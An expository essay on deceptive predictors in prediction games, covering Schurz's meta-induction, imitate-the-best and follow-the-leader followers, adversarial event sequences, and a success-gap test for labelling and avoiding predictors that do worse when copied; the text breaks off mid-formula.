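# Defining deception in prediction games by a predictor's record or by its algorithm

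## Prediction games and followers who copy the best predictor

A prediction game is a simple model of forecasting that philosophers and computer scientists use to study when a good track record is worth trusting. It consists of a sequence of events, a finite set of predictors who forecast each event before it happens, and a rule for scoring the forecasts. A predictor may be a person, a computer program or a formula, so long as others can see its forecasts. One player, the follower, needs no theory of the events, because it bases its forecasts on the other predictors' forecasts and their records so far.

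A follower who copies the predictor with the best record can lose heavily if that predictor does well while nobody copies it and badly as soon as somebody does. Writers on these games call such predictors deceivers, but it is less clear how to define deception. The definition could be based on a predictor's visible record of successes and failures or on the rule that produces its forecasts, and the two definitions do not always cover the same predictors. Most of the philosophical theory comes from Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, who calls the follower a meta-inductivist. He took up prediction games to answer David Hume's question of what justifies anyone in expecting the future to resemble the past.

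### Scoring the forecasts

In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), an overview of his programme, Schurz codes every event as a number between 0 and 1. A yes/no event, such as rain tomorrow, has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. He rescales the possible values of a graded event, such as a share price, to fit the same range. In each round, every predictor forecasts the next event. Once the event's value is known, each forecast scores 1 minus its loss, which measures how far the forecast was from that value.

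With plain yes/no forecasts this comes to one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Real-valued forecasts can earn part of a point. The simplest loss is the distance between forecast and event, so that

score = 1 − |forecast − event|.

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 earns 0.7 points if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. As Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, this rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for saying so, but 0.7 points for announcing 1. Penalizing the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) removes this incentive, because the honest forecast then has an expected loss of 0.21 and a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. Any judgment based on a predictor's record therefore also depends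 on the scoring rule.

A predictor's success rate is its total score divided by the number of rounds played. For yes/no forecasts, this rate is the share of right answers.

In *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*, Thorn states the convention that the other predictors announce their forecasts first, so the follower can repeat one of them. The simplest rule for choosing which forecast to copy is imitate-the-best. In each round, the follower takes the predictor with the highest success rate up to the previous round as its favourite and copies that predictor's forecast. It switches as soon as another predictor has a higher rate, and it settles ties by an ordering fixed in advance. In machine learning this rule is called follow-the-leader, as Bakshi notes in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*.

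In this example, three predictors forecast the weather for five rounds, and a follower copies the best predictor. Ties go to A first, then B, then C. Predictor C forecasts rain every day. The number after each forecast is its score.

| Round | Totals before the round (A, B, C) | Favourite | A | B | C | Follower | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A | dry (1) | rain (0) | rain (0) | dry (1) | dry |
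| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | A | rain (0) | dry (1) | rain (0) | rain (0) | dry |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | A | dry (0) | rain (1) | rain (1) | dry (0) | rain |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | B | dry (1) | dry (1) | rain (0) | dry (1) | dry |
| 5 | 2, 3, 1 | B | dry (0) | dry (0) | rain (1) | dry (0) | rain |

After five rounds, A has 2 points, B has 3 and C has 2, so their success rates are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The follower has 2 points and a success rate of 0.4. Its regret is the best predictor's total score minus its own, which is 3 − 2 = 1 point, or 0.2 per round.

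Regret compares the follower's score with that of the best single predictor in hindsight, not with the score from copying the right predictor each day, which in this game would have been all 5 points. *Epistemic Engineering* (Feldbacher-Escamilla, 2019) defines regret for any pair of players, and it is negative when the follower has outscored the other player.

The follower scored worse than B in rounds 2 and 3, when it copied A while B was right. It could not avoid this, because it could learn that B was the better predictor only from the results. In the lecture slides *Metainduction*, Schurz (2020) calls this the delay problem, in which the follower loses about a point each time it has to find out that the lead has changed.

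If the lead changes only finitely often, the follower's regret stays bounded. Suppose that from some round N onwards one predictor always has strictly the highest success rate. Up to round N the follower can lose at most one point per round against that predictor, and from then on it makes the same forecasts and loses nothing more. Its regret therefore never exceeds N, and after n rounds its success rate falls short of the best by at most N/n, which shrinks towards zero. In one of the simulations in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* the lead settled after round 170, so the shortfall is at most 0.17 after 1,000 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

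All of this depends on one predictor eventually keeping the lead. If predictors do worse whenever they lead, the lead can keep changing forever, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### From Hume's problem to the choice among predictors

Such games interest philosophers because they bear on induction, the practice of projecting observed patterns onto unobserved cases. Hume argued that nobody can show induction to be reliable. There is no logical proof, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Observation can't establish induction's reliability either, because the conclusion concerns unobserved cases. Induction has succeeded in the past, but to infer from past success that a method will go on succeeding is itself an induction. Appealing to probability doesn't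 avoid the problem, since past frequencies of success bear on the future only if we already project them.

Wesley Salmon showed in 1957 why we should not accept the circular defence of induction. Counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far, has a poor record, so by its own standard it should do well from now on. This argument has the same form as the inductive defence of induction but supports the opposite conclusion.

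In the 1930s and 1940s, Hans Reichenbach accepted that no one can show induction to be reliable and tried only to show that it is the best method available. He compared the inductivist to a fisherman who does not know whether there are fish in the sea. Taking a net is still sensible, because he may catch something with it and will catch nothing without it.

Reichenbach argued that induction succeeds if any method does. His inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If a long-run frequency exists, the rule will approach it, and if none exists, he reasoned, no method has anything to find. Sterkenburg objects that a sequence without a stable long-run frequency may still have plenty of structure for another method to exploit, and that we can't rule out in advance a clairvoyant who foresees each event. If a soothsayer called every toss of a fair coin correctly,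 a scientific forecaster could still expect to be right only half the time.

A simple inductive rule can fail even on an orderly sequence. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* gives the example of a rule that forecasts 1 in the first round and whenever at least half of the events so far were 1s, and forecasts 0 otherwise. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … this rule is always wrong, so the counter-inductive rule that forecasts the opposite is always right. Hilary Putnam showed more generally that for any method without foresight, one can construct a sequence on which it fails and a second method that forecasts that sequence perfectly. Therefore, no method that uses only past events can be the best in all circumstances.

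Reichenbach had found part of a solution. He remarked that if a soothsayer kept succeeding, an inductivist would notice and could project that success like any other regularity. But he never showed that an inductivist who did this would end up doing as well as the soothsayer.

Schurz starts from that remark. He separates object-induction, which projects patterns in the events, from meta-induction, which projects the success of the predictors, and he claims that the second is the best one can do. In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), he argued that some followers' strategies will, in any possible world, come close to the success of the best accessible predictor. Putnam's construction is no longer a strong objection to such a strategy. It still yields a rival that beats the follower on some sequence, but the follower can copy the rival's forecasts if it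 can see them. A rival whose forecasts nobody can see doesn't help anyone decide what to believe.

Imitate-the-best cannot support a claim that strong, as its need for a settled lead suggests. Schurz relies instead on a strategy that takes a weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.

The claim is that the follower is optimal, but an optimal method can still have dismal results. If every predictor does badly, the follower will too, though it will still be, in Schurz's phrase, the best of a bad lot. He wants a worst-case guarantee that the follower's shortfall per round will vanish in the long run, on every sequence of events and with any finite set of accessible predictors.

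In a second step, he returns to Hume. He argues that inductive methods have so far clearly outperformed the non-inductive methods people have access to, so a meta-inductivist has good reason to keep preferring them. Sterkenburg objects that this justifies following induction only for now. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, agrees that the verdict is relative to present evidence and that later evidence could overturn it, but he doesn't consider this a defect because the same is true of any scientific theory.

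Schurz treats each prediction game as a possible world and places no restrictions on what happens in it, so deceivers are allowed from the start. Events may follow a law, have no stable frequency, or always turn out the opposite of what some predictor forecast. The predictors may include clairvoyants and players whose only purpose is to mislead the follower. Assuming that the world is well behaved would mean assuming something about the unobserved, which Hume said nobody was entitled to do, even though it would be much easier to prove something about honest predictors in such a world. For Schurz's purposes, a single possible world in which deceivers ruin a strategy is therefore enough to disqualify it, however rare deceivers may be in practice.

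Feldbacher-Escamilla describes the same demand as a game against nature. Nature can range from an angel that makes each forecast come true to a demon, like Descartes's evil genius, that picks whichever event makes the forecast worst. If a sceptic insists on the demon, nobody can promise a high score, because the demon can keep a player's score low in every round. Low regret is a more modest aim, and the demon may be unable to prevent it, since the events that hurt the follower also lower the score of any predictor who made the same forecast.

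### Seeing the forecasts and knowing the procedure

Schurz's guarantee covers only predictors that are accessible to the follower. At minimum, the follower must know what the predictor forecasts and how well it has done, which Schurz calls external access. Somebody who consults a soothsayer, or reads the forecasts of a bank that keeps its model secret, has this kind of access. They need not understand the method, but the predictor has to be there, making its forecasts. A follower with internal access understands the method and can carry it out alone, and so can simulate the predictor when it is absent.

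Schurz distinguished output-accessibility from internal accessibility in a 2008 passage that the forum post *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction* reproduces. He wrote that output access lets a follower imitate a better strategy, while internal access lets it learn to reproduce that strategy. Imitation requires only output access, as does the proof that imitate-the-best succeeds once the lead stops changing. But someone who wants to know whether a predictor is a deceiver may well want more than its outputs.

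An example from outside forecasting shows how much more there is to know. Two ushers have to say whether a party of guests will divide evenly into couples. The first lines the guests up two by two and looks for someone left over. The second counts them and checks whether the last digit of the total is even. The two procedures give the same answer for every possible party, so they have the same extension, which is the complete list of answers, one for each possible case. But they are different algorithms, because they reach those answers by different steps.

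A predictor also has an extension and an algorithm. Feldbacher-Escamilla treats a forecasting method as a function from inputs to forecasts. The input may be past weather, alone or together with other players' forecasts and success rates. The extension pairs every possible input with a forecast, and the algorithm is the rule for producing the forecast from the input. The algorithm determines the extension, but two predictors with the same extension may use different algorithms, as the ushers do.

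The visible record is smaller than either because it covers only the inputs that have come up. Bakshi uses this against Schurz's second step. For any inductive method with a good record up to round n, one can describe another that agrees with it until then and departs from it in round n + 1, another that departs in round n + 2, and so on without end. All of them have the same success rate at round n.

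Under an extensional definition, whether a predictor is a deceiver depends only on its record, which consists of its forecasts, its scores, and the rounds in which it was the favourite. Under an algorithmic definition, it depends on the rule that produced the forecasts. In the weather game above, A and the follower both forecast dry, rain, dry, dry, dry, but A may have been reading a barometer, while the follower copied A three times and B twice. In round 6 the follower will copy B, who leads by 3 points to 2, so its forecast will differ from A's if A and B disagree.

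## How a predictor can defeat a follower that copies it

Two predictors can keep the lead changing forever and make a follower that uses imitate-the-best wrong in every round. Suppose A and B forecast a yes/no event in each round, and each is wrong when it is the favourite and right when it is not. A is the favourite when their records are tied.

| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Favourite | A's score | B's score | Follower's score |
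|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the follower copies A, which is wrong, while B is right. B now leads, so the follower copies B in round 2, when B is wrong and A is right. The totals are then tied, and the cycle repeats. After any even number of rounds, A and B each have a success rate of 1/2, and the follower has a rate of 0. The follower's regret is 50 points after 100 rounds and 500 after 1,000.

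Imitate-the-best is therefore not optimal in all games, because its shortfall in this game stays at 1/2 per round however long the game lasts. The success rates of A and B both converge to 1/2, but this does not prevent the shortfall, because the two predictors never stop overtaking each other.

To do this, A and B must know who the favourite is before they forecast. They can easily work this out, because the records are public and anyone can apply the follower's rule to them. They must also know the right answer, since a predictor that can reliably get a yes/no event wrong could just as reliably get it right. A and B are in effect perfect forecasters who deliberately lose half their points.

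Deceivers whose own opinions are sometimes wrong can still make the follower do badly. Suppose A and B each have an opinion that is right 80% of the time. Each announces its opinion when it is not the favourite and the opposite when it is. The follower copies the favourite, so it is right about 20% of the time. A and B together still average one correct prediction per round, so the better of them has a success rate of about 1/2 or more.

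### Waiting for a clear lead

Imitate-the-best switches to any predictor with the slightest lead, so an obvious remedy is a more cautious follower. Schurz's cautious version drops its favourite only when a rival's success rate is higher by more than a fixed margin. This solves a milder problem, in which two good predictors keep overtaking each other by tiny amounts. A follower that switches every time can lose a point with each switch, while a cautious one keeps its favourite and loses very little. As Feldbacher-Escamilla reports, Schurz proved that the cautious follower gets to within roughly the margin of the best success rate if the leading predictors' rates eventually stay that close together.

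Requiring a margin before switching doesn't help the follower against A and B. Suppose the margin is 0.05. After round 1, B leads by 1 point to 0, and the follower switches to B. In round 2, B errs and A draws level. The follower stays with B because the scores are tied, and B errs again in round 3. A now leads by 2 points to 1, so the follower switches back to A, which then starts to err.

As the game goes on, the same margin equals more points, about 5 at round 100 and 50 at round 1,000, so the follower keeps each favourite for longer. Around round 1,000, it keeps the same one for about 100 rounds and is wrong in all of them. The success rates of A and B swing between roughly 0.475 and 0.525, while the follower's stays at 0.

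No other rule for choosing a favourite would help, as long as A and B can anticipate the choice. Whichever predictor the follower copies is wrong, so the follower never scores. The other predictor is right, so A and B together score exactly one point per round, and after n rounds the better of them has at least n/2. Schurz states as a theorem that no method that copies one favourite at a time can be optimal in every game. A follower could try to hide its choice by adding randomness, as in a version of follow-the-leader that Feldbacher-Escamilla mentions. This protects the follower only if the deceivers can't foresee the random part.

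Schurz also simulates such a game in *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, where a cautious follower with a margin of 0.05 plays against four deceivers, each of which errs if and only if the follower is copying it. The follower guesses the first event correctly and is wrong in every round after that, so its success rate sinks towards zero. The deceivers' success rates average 3/4.

These numbers follow from the set-up. One of the four deceivers is wrong in each round, so the average has to be 3/4, and with ten deceivers it would be 9/10. The simulation is best read as an illustration of the theorem, since it doesn't measure how often such predictors occur in practice.

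Schurz's real-world example is a stock market bubble. Somebody forecasts that a share will bring high returns, many investors buy it, and the share crashes because the business behind it can't support the price. An investor who copies whichever forecaster has done best may be caught in such crashes repeatedly. But the investors' money changed the outcome, and the forecaster might have made the same forecast if nobody had been listening.

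### Hostile predictors and hostile events

A follower can thus fail because the predictors react to it or because the events go against its forecasts. In the game with A and B, the events can be anything. If it rains every day, a follower that ignores both predictors and always forecasts rain will have a perfect score whatever A and B do.

Now suppose the predictors never react to anything. A always forecasts 1 and B always forecasts 0, but each event is the opposite of the follower's forecast. In round 1 the follower copies A and forecasts 1, the event is 0, and B gets the point. In round 2 it copies B and forecasts 0, the event is 1, and A gets the point. The scores in every round are the same as in the table above, although neither predictor has done anything that looks like deception.

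Feldbacher-Escamilla traces this construction to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover. It defeats more followers than a pair of deceivers does, because it works against any follower that must forecast yes or no and whose forecast the adversary can anticipate, whether the follower copies a favourite, takes a vote or uses its own theory of the weather. The follower is always wrong. A and B each make a constant forecast, and one of them is right in each round, so at least one of them has a success rate of at least 1/2.

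Feldbacher-Escamilla uses the phrase "logic of deceivability" to mean the options open to an adversary who chooses the events. His everyday example is spam. A filter has to classify each message, and spammers design theirs to be misclassified.

The harm this adversary can do depends on what limits it. Suppose one of the n predictors is always right, though the follower doesn't know which. The adversary may still pick each event after seeing the forecasts, but it must always leave at least one predictor with a flawless record.

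Under this restriction a follower can do very well with the halving algorithm. The follower keeps a list of the predictors that have never been wrong and forecasts whatever the majority of them forecast. Whenever the follower makes a mistake, at least half of the predictors on the list have made the same mistake, and it strikes them off. After k mistakes at most n/2ᵏ predictors remain. Since the flawless one always remains, n/2ᵏ can't fall below 1, and so

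k ≤ log₂(n).

The follower makes at most 3 mistakes with 8 predictors and at most 9 with 1,000, however long the game lasts.

Imitate-the-best also makes a bounded number of mistakes in this setting, but the bound is higher. It copies the first predictor in its tie-breaking order that has never been wrong, and each mistake may eliminate only that predictor. It can therefore make up to n − 1 mistakes, which is 7 with 8 predictors and 999 with 1,000.

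The adversary can force all 3 mistakes on a halving follower with 8 predictors only if the predictors split four against four, the remaining four split two against two, and the last two disagree. If seven forecast rain and one forecasts a dry day, the adversary can make the majority wrong, but then only one predictor is left and the adversary can't fool the follower again. The order of events can also change the number of mistakes. With one set of four predictors that Feldbacher-Escamilla describes, the adversary can fool the halving follower only once, but it can do so twice if the first two events are swapped.

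The computer scientist Nick Littlestone worked out how to measure the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible follower with a given set of predictors. This number can be far below log₂(n). For example, it is 1 if each predictor forecasts rain on exactly one day and no two pick the same day, however many predictors there are.

The halving limit also holds against hostile predictors. The halving algorithm drops a predictor after its first error, whatever the reason, so a deceiver can mislead it only once. But the limit requires a predictor that never errs. With A and B, the algorithm has no predictors left after two rounds.

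### Misleading an opponent who learns from past play

Deceiving the follower does not raise A's or B's score, since either could have been right in every round. In other games, a player does gain by misleading a learner, and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. In its model, two players each choose an action in every round, and the two choices together determine what each player receives.

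One player, the opponent, learns by follow-the-leader. It adds up what each of its actions would have earned against everything the other player has done so far, and picks the action with the highest total. This is imitate-the-best with actions in place of predictors. The rule is sensible if the other player's next move is like a random draw from its past moves, but a player who knows that the opponent relies on this assumption can exploit it. The paper's example is a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money.

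Measuring the gain requires knowing what the player could have earned honestly. Ahmadi and colleagues count play as non-deceptive if the player announces fixed probabilities for its actions and sticks to them, so randomizing is not deception in itself. The deception bonus is the most that any sequence of actions can earn against the learner, minus the most that an announced policy could earn over the same number of rounds.

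One of the games amounts to matching coins. Each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the opponent wins a point from the other player, and if they differ, it loses one. The opponent may also sit out, which earns it a tiny fraction of a point and gives the other player nothing. An honest player can't get more than 0. If it announces equal probabilities for heads and tails, the opponent sits out, and if it clearly favours one side, the opponent shows that side.

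A misleading player can simply alternate, starting with tails:

| Round | Opponent's totals before the round (heads, tails, sitting out) | Opponent | Misleading player | Misleading player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, tiny | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, tiny | sits out | tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, tiny | tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, tiny | sits out | tails | 0 |

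Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat indefinitely. Over 1,000 rounds, the misleading player earns 501 points, compared with 0 for the best honest policy. The bonus grows in proportion to the length of the game, even though no round is worth more than one point.

The gain from misleading the opponent can also be arbitrarily large. For example, the misleading player could have a third action that takes a prize from the opponent if the opponent is sitting out and is otherwise worth nothing. The player shows tails, then heads, and takes the prize in round 3, when the opponent sits out. After that loss the opponent never sits out again, and its coin is wrong in every remaining round, just as the follower was always wrong about A and B. With a prize of 1,000 points and 100 rounds, the misleading player earns 1,099 points, while the best honest policy earns less than the tiny payments would total over the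 whole game.

Other games have no bonus. If the opponent has one action that is best whatever the other player does, its expectations don't affect its choice, so there is no point in manipulating them.

When deception does benefit a player, the player may have to give up points first. In another of the paper's games, a player who takes the best payoff in every round gets 1 point per round, while a player who gives up every odd round collects a prize, which can be any size, in every even round. In a more elaborate game, built on the prime numbers 2, 3 and 5, the player must earn nothing for at least 31 rounds before it can collect.

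Ahmadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to get even within a constant factor of the best deceptive payoff against follow-the-leader, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The result gives the learner only limited protection, because plain alternation was enough to mislead it in the coin game.

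Anyone who looked at the order of the moves would easily spot that alternation. Follow-the-leader counts only how often the other player has shown heads and tails, so after every second round it treats the two as equally likely. Imitate-the-best similarly uses only the number of points A and B have earned. It doesn't take into account that each earned points only when imitate-the-best was copying someone else.

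## Labelling a deceiver from its success record

The follower can account for this by also recording which predictor was its favourite in each round. It can then check whether a predictor does worse when followed, even without knowing how the predictor makes its forecasts.

An extensional definition turns this check into a label. It counts a predictor as a deceiver if its overall success rate exceeds its success when followed by more than a threshold ε, which the follower chooses in advance:

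success rate − success when followed > ε.

The left-hand side is the gap. Both rates change as the game goes on, so a predictor may be a deceiver at round 200 even if it wasn't one at round 100.

Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, define the most extreme deceivers by their rule rather than by their success record. These "systematic deceivers" foresee every event and, like A and B, forecast it as badly as possible when followed and as well as possible otherwise. A follower that sees only forecasts can't check whether a predictor uses this rule, but it can see the effect in a yes/no game, where a systematic deceiver is always wrong when followed. Its gap therefore equals its overall success rate. The gap was 1/2 for both A and B, and it averaged about 3/4 for the four deceivers in Schurz's simulation.

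The extensional definition doesn't require foresight. The two deceivers whose opinions were right only 80% of the time each had a gap of about 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

### Computing the gap

The follower keeps four totals for each predictor: the number of rounds played, the predictor's score in those rounds, the number of rounds in which it was the favourite, and its score in those. Before each event, the follower writes down its favourite. After seeing the event, it updates the first two totals for every predictor and the last two for the favourite only. Dividing each score by the matching number of rounds gives the two success rates.

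The log has to show which predictor's forecast the follower copied, because that predictor does not always have the best record. A cautious follower may keep copying a predictor after another has overtaken its score. If the follower chooses partly at random, nobody can reconstruct its choices from the scores later, so it has to record them as it makes them.

Suppose a predictor was right in 140 of 200 yes/no rounds. The follower copied its prediction in 80 of the 200 rounds, and the predictor was right in 40 of those 80.

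| | Rounds | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Not followed | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| All rounds | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The predictor is a deceiver if ε is 0.10 but not if ε is 0.25. It is also not a deceiver if ε is exactly 0.20, because the gap has to exceed the threshold.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the predictor did worse when followed. The predictor may have misled the follower on purpose or been honest but unlucky. Any other predictor with the same numbers in the table would get the same label.

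However, the label depends on the follower, so "deceiver" is short for "deceiver of this follower". For a second follower who had copied the same predictor in the other 120 rounds, success when followed would have been 0.83 and the gap −0.13. Thorn and Schurz allow several followers in the same prediction game, and a predictor can be a deceiver relative to one of them and a reliable guide for another.

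This creates a loophole for duplicates. Suppose two predictors always make the same forecast, and the follower's tie-breaking order puts one of them first. Only that one is ever the favourite, so only it can be labelled. If it is, the follower turns to the duplicate, which has the same scores but no followed rounds. Thorn and Schurz remark that a follower who averages forecasts can treat predictors with identical forecasts as one without losing its guarantee. A follower that labels predictors would do well to merge them too, although this won't catch a near-duplicate that differs in a few unimportant rounds.

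### The baseline, the threshold and the minimum number of rounds

The overall success rate is a slightly odd baseline because it includes the followed rounds. If the follower copied a predictor in a share f of all rounds, then

gap = (1 − f) × (success when not followed − success when followed).

In the example f is 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.33 gives 0.20. Suppose the predictor is still right half the time when followed and five times in six otherwise, but the follower copies it in 180 of the 200 rounds. Its overall success rate drops to 0.53 and its gap to 0.03, which would be below almost any threshold even though the predictor's behaviour hasn't changed.

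Using success when not followed as the baseline avoids this, since the difference is 0.33 in both cases. It is therefore better for testing whether a predictor reacts to being followed, but it may be calculated from very few rounds, only 20 in the second case. The advantage of the overall rate is that imitate-the-best ranks predictors by it and it is used to calculate the follower's regret. With the overall rate as the baseline, the gap measures how far a follower who copies a predictor with a success rate of 0.70 falls short of 0.70.

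The right size for ε depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that every event has the value 0.6, and that a predictor forecasts 0 when followed and 0.6 otherwise. The follower copies it in half of the rounds. If the score is one minus the distance between forecast and event, the predictor scores 0.4 when followed and 1 otherwise, so its rate when followed is 0.3 below its overall rate of 0.7. If the distance is squared, it scores 0.64 and 1, and its rate when followed is 0.18 below its overall rate of 0.82. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore label the predictor a deceiver under the first rule but not under the second.

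Even with a sensible threshold, the label is unreliable if it rests on one or two followed rounds. For example, a predictor that was right in nine out of ten rounds has a gap of 0.9 if the follower followed it only in the round it got wrong. The follower therefore needs a minimum number of followed rounds before applying the test.

Some simple statistics help in choosing the minimum. Suppose a predictor has a 0.7 chance of being right in every round, whether or not anybody is copying it, and the follower copies it in a fixed 40% of rounds. Its true gap is zero, but the gap in the record will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

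√(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 / m),

where m is the number of followed rounds. This is about 0.13 after 8 followed rounds and 0.04 after 80. A gap of 0.20 is thus five standard deviations from zero in the 200-round example, but it would be only 1.6 if the game had lasted 20 rounds with everything else in proportion. (The formula assumes that the predictor's luck had no influence on when the follower copied it, which is not quite true of imitate-the-best.)

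A deceiver can mislead the follower freely until it has been followed for the minimum number of rounds. With ten predictors and a minimum of 20 followed rounds each, the follower may lose up to 200 rounds before it can label them all. If the labels are permanent, this loss happens only once and matters less as the game goes on. The follower needs fewer rounds when the gap is large, so it could use a minimum of, say, 10 rounds for gaps above 0.5 and a higher minimum for smaller gaps.

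### How much to remember and when to lift a label

A follower that counts every past round is slow to detect a change. Suppose a predictor has been right in all of its first 1,000 rounds and the follower copied it in half of them. The predictor then starts to err whenever it is followed, and the follower stays with it because no rival has a success rate above 0.85. With ε at 0.10, the predictor is labelled a deceiver only after 150 wrong forecasts in a row. After 149, its success rate is still 0.870 overall and 0.770 when followed, because its earlier correct forecasts still count.

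If the follower looks only at the last 100 rounds, and had been copying the predictor in alternate rounds before the change, it notices after 13 or 14 errors. But a short memory can also hide a deceiver. If the follower copied a predictor in every one of the last 100 rounds, the gap between the two success rates is zero, even if all 100 forecasts were wrong. The follower could avoid this by comparing the predictor's recent success rate when followed with its success rate over the whole game.

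A short memory can also erase the evidence for a label. Once the follower stops copying a predictor, the followed rounds drop out of the last 100 until none remain. If the label then lapses, the deceiver can start misleading the follower again. With a minimum of 10 followed rounds, it could do so in roughly one round out of ten for as long as the game lasts.

With a complete memory, the opposite problem arises. A labelled predictor is no longer followed, so its success rate when followed stays fixed and the gap can change only through its overall success rate. Suppose the predictor in the 200-round example is labelled and is then right in 100 of the next 120 rounds, as it was before when nobody was copying it. These good forecasts worsen its position by raising its overall success rate to 0.75 and its gap to 0.25.

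The predictor could lose the label by forecasting badly. If it were right in only half of the next 200 rounds, its overall success rate would drop to 0.60 and its gap to 0.10, which no longer exceeds a threshold of 0.10. A rule that lifts the label whenever the gap stops exceeding the threshold would therefore readmit predictors only for getting worse.

A more sensible way to lift a label is to exclude the predictor for a fixed number of rounds and then start a new followed record for it. If the exclusion lasts 1,000 rounds and the minimum is 20 followed rounds, the follower loses about 20 rounds in every 1,020 to an incorrigible deceiver, or 2% indefinitely. The follower can bring this rate towards zero by doubling the exclusion each time. After a million rounds, the same deceiver would have had about ten chances, and the follower would have lost about 200 rounds, or 0.02%. An honest predictor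 that was labelled through bad luck, or that has since improved, would still eventually get another chance.

### A follower that avoids labelled predictors

The obvious use for the label is to avoid copying predictors that have it. Schurz (2019), in *Hume's problem solved*, lists this strategy, "deception detection and avoidance meta-induction", among the methods that copy one favourite at a time. In its simplest form, the follower computes every predictor's gap before each round, excludes those above ε and applies imitate-the-best to the rest. This is less strict than the halving algorithm, which excludes a predictor after a single mistake. A predictor that is wrong in half of all rounds can remain eligible indefinitely, provided it is no worse when followed.

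Suppose the two deceivers A and B play alongside an honest predictor C, which is right in 40% of rounds and never takes the lead from them. The threshold is 0.10, the minimum is 10 followed rounds, and labels are permanent. For the first 19 rounds, the follower alternates between A and B and is always wrong. By then it has followed A 10 times and A's gap is 0.47, so it crosses out A. In round 20 it copies B, is wrong again, and crosses out B, so it copies C from then on.

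The table shows the points after 1,000 rounds, with those of a follower that uses plain imitate-the-best for comparison.

| | With imitate-the-best | With the avoiding follower |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 990 |
| B | 500 | 990 |
| C | 400 | 400 |
| Follower | 0 | 392 |
| Follower's regret | 500 | 598 |

The avoiding follower scores 392 points instead of none, but its regret is higher. A and B are wrong only when followed, so once the follower stops following them they are right in every round, and the best success rate in the game rises towards 1. Ranking the two strategies by regret alone would therefore favour the one that never scores.

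The avoiding follower can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best unlabelled predictor. In the example it finishes only 8 points behind C, and it loses all 8 in the first 20 rounds. As with imitate-the-best, the follower can never fall more than N points behind if, from round N onwards, the labels stop changing and one unlabelled predictor keeps the lead among the unlabelled. Thorn calls the assumption of a lasting best predictor "rather strong" when it covers all predictors. Here it has to hold only among the unlabelled ones, and excluding A and B removes the most troublesome cause of an endlessly changing lead.

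Something can be said even if the unlabelled predictors go on overtaking each other. Suppose that after n rounds the follower has spent L rounds on predictors that now have a label or have not yet reached the minimum. Suppose also that every other predictor it copied has an overall success rate within δ of the best unlabelled one. Each of these predictors scored, when followed, at least its overall rate minus ε. The follower's success rate is therefore below that of the best unlabelled predictor by at most

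ε + δ + L/n.

With ε at 0.10, δ at 0.02 and 200 wasted rounds out of 10,000, the total is 0.14. The δ is necessary because the gap compares a predictor only with itself. A predictor that is right half the time, whether or not it is followed, has a gap of zero but is still a bad choice if another predictor is right 80% of the time.

Neither result gives a guarantee relative to the predictors that the follower has excluded, and no refinement of the label could provide one in all games. Schurz's theorem about methods with a single favourite also applies to the avoiding follower, because it still copies only one predictor at a time. Anyone who wants a guarantee relative to all the predictors can weight them instead.

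The promise is also empty if every predictor is labelled a deceiver. Without C, the follower would have ruled out both A and B after 20 rounds and had no predictor left to copy. Thorn and Schurz have their weighted follower guess at random when no predictor is outperforming it, and the avoiding follower could do the same. If the events don't react to its guesses, it will be right in about 490 of the remaining 980 rounds. A and B will each have 990 points by round 1,000, so the follower's regret will be about 500, the same as with imitate-the-best.

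A follower with its own method, such as projecting the frequency of rain so far, could use that instead of guessing. It could also go back to the labelled predictor with the highest success when followed, which is reasonable if the gaps are small. With ε at 0.10, a predictor that is right in 85% of all rounds and 70% of followed rounds gets a label, but copying it still beats guessing. Going back to A or B would achieve nothing, because their success when followed is 0.

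In yes/no games, the follower might act on the opposite of a known deceiver's forecast. If a predictor is right only 20% of the time when followed, the opposite forecast is right 80% of the time. This works until the deceiver detects the reversal and starts forecasting truthfully.

The follower can't know in advance whether it will need a fallback, because it can't know whether the pool contains a good predictor that will avoid being labelled a deceiver. Feldbacher-Escamilla makes a similar point about games in which one predictor is always right. An outside observer who knows that a game is of this kind can prove that a certain method will succeed in it, but the player using that method may have no way to tell.

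### Why a small gap limits the harm

One might object that this definition is too crude to have anything to do with deception, since it ignores both the predictor's intentions and its method. The best reply is that it limits how much harm an undetected deceiver can do. If a predictor's gap is no larger than ε, its success when followed is at least its overall success rate minus ε. After m followed rounds, the follower has lost at most

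ε × m

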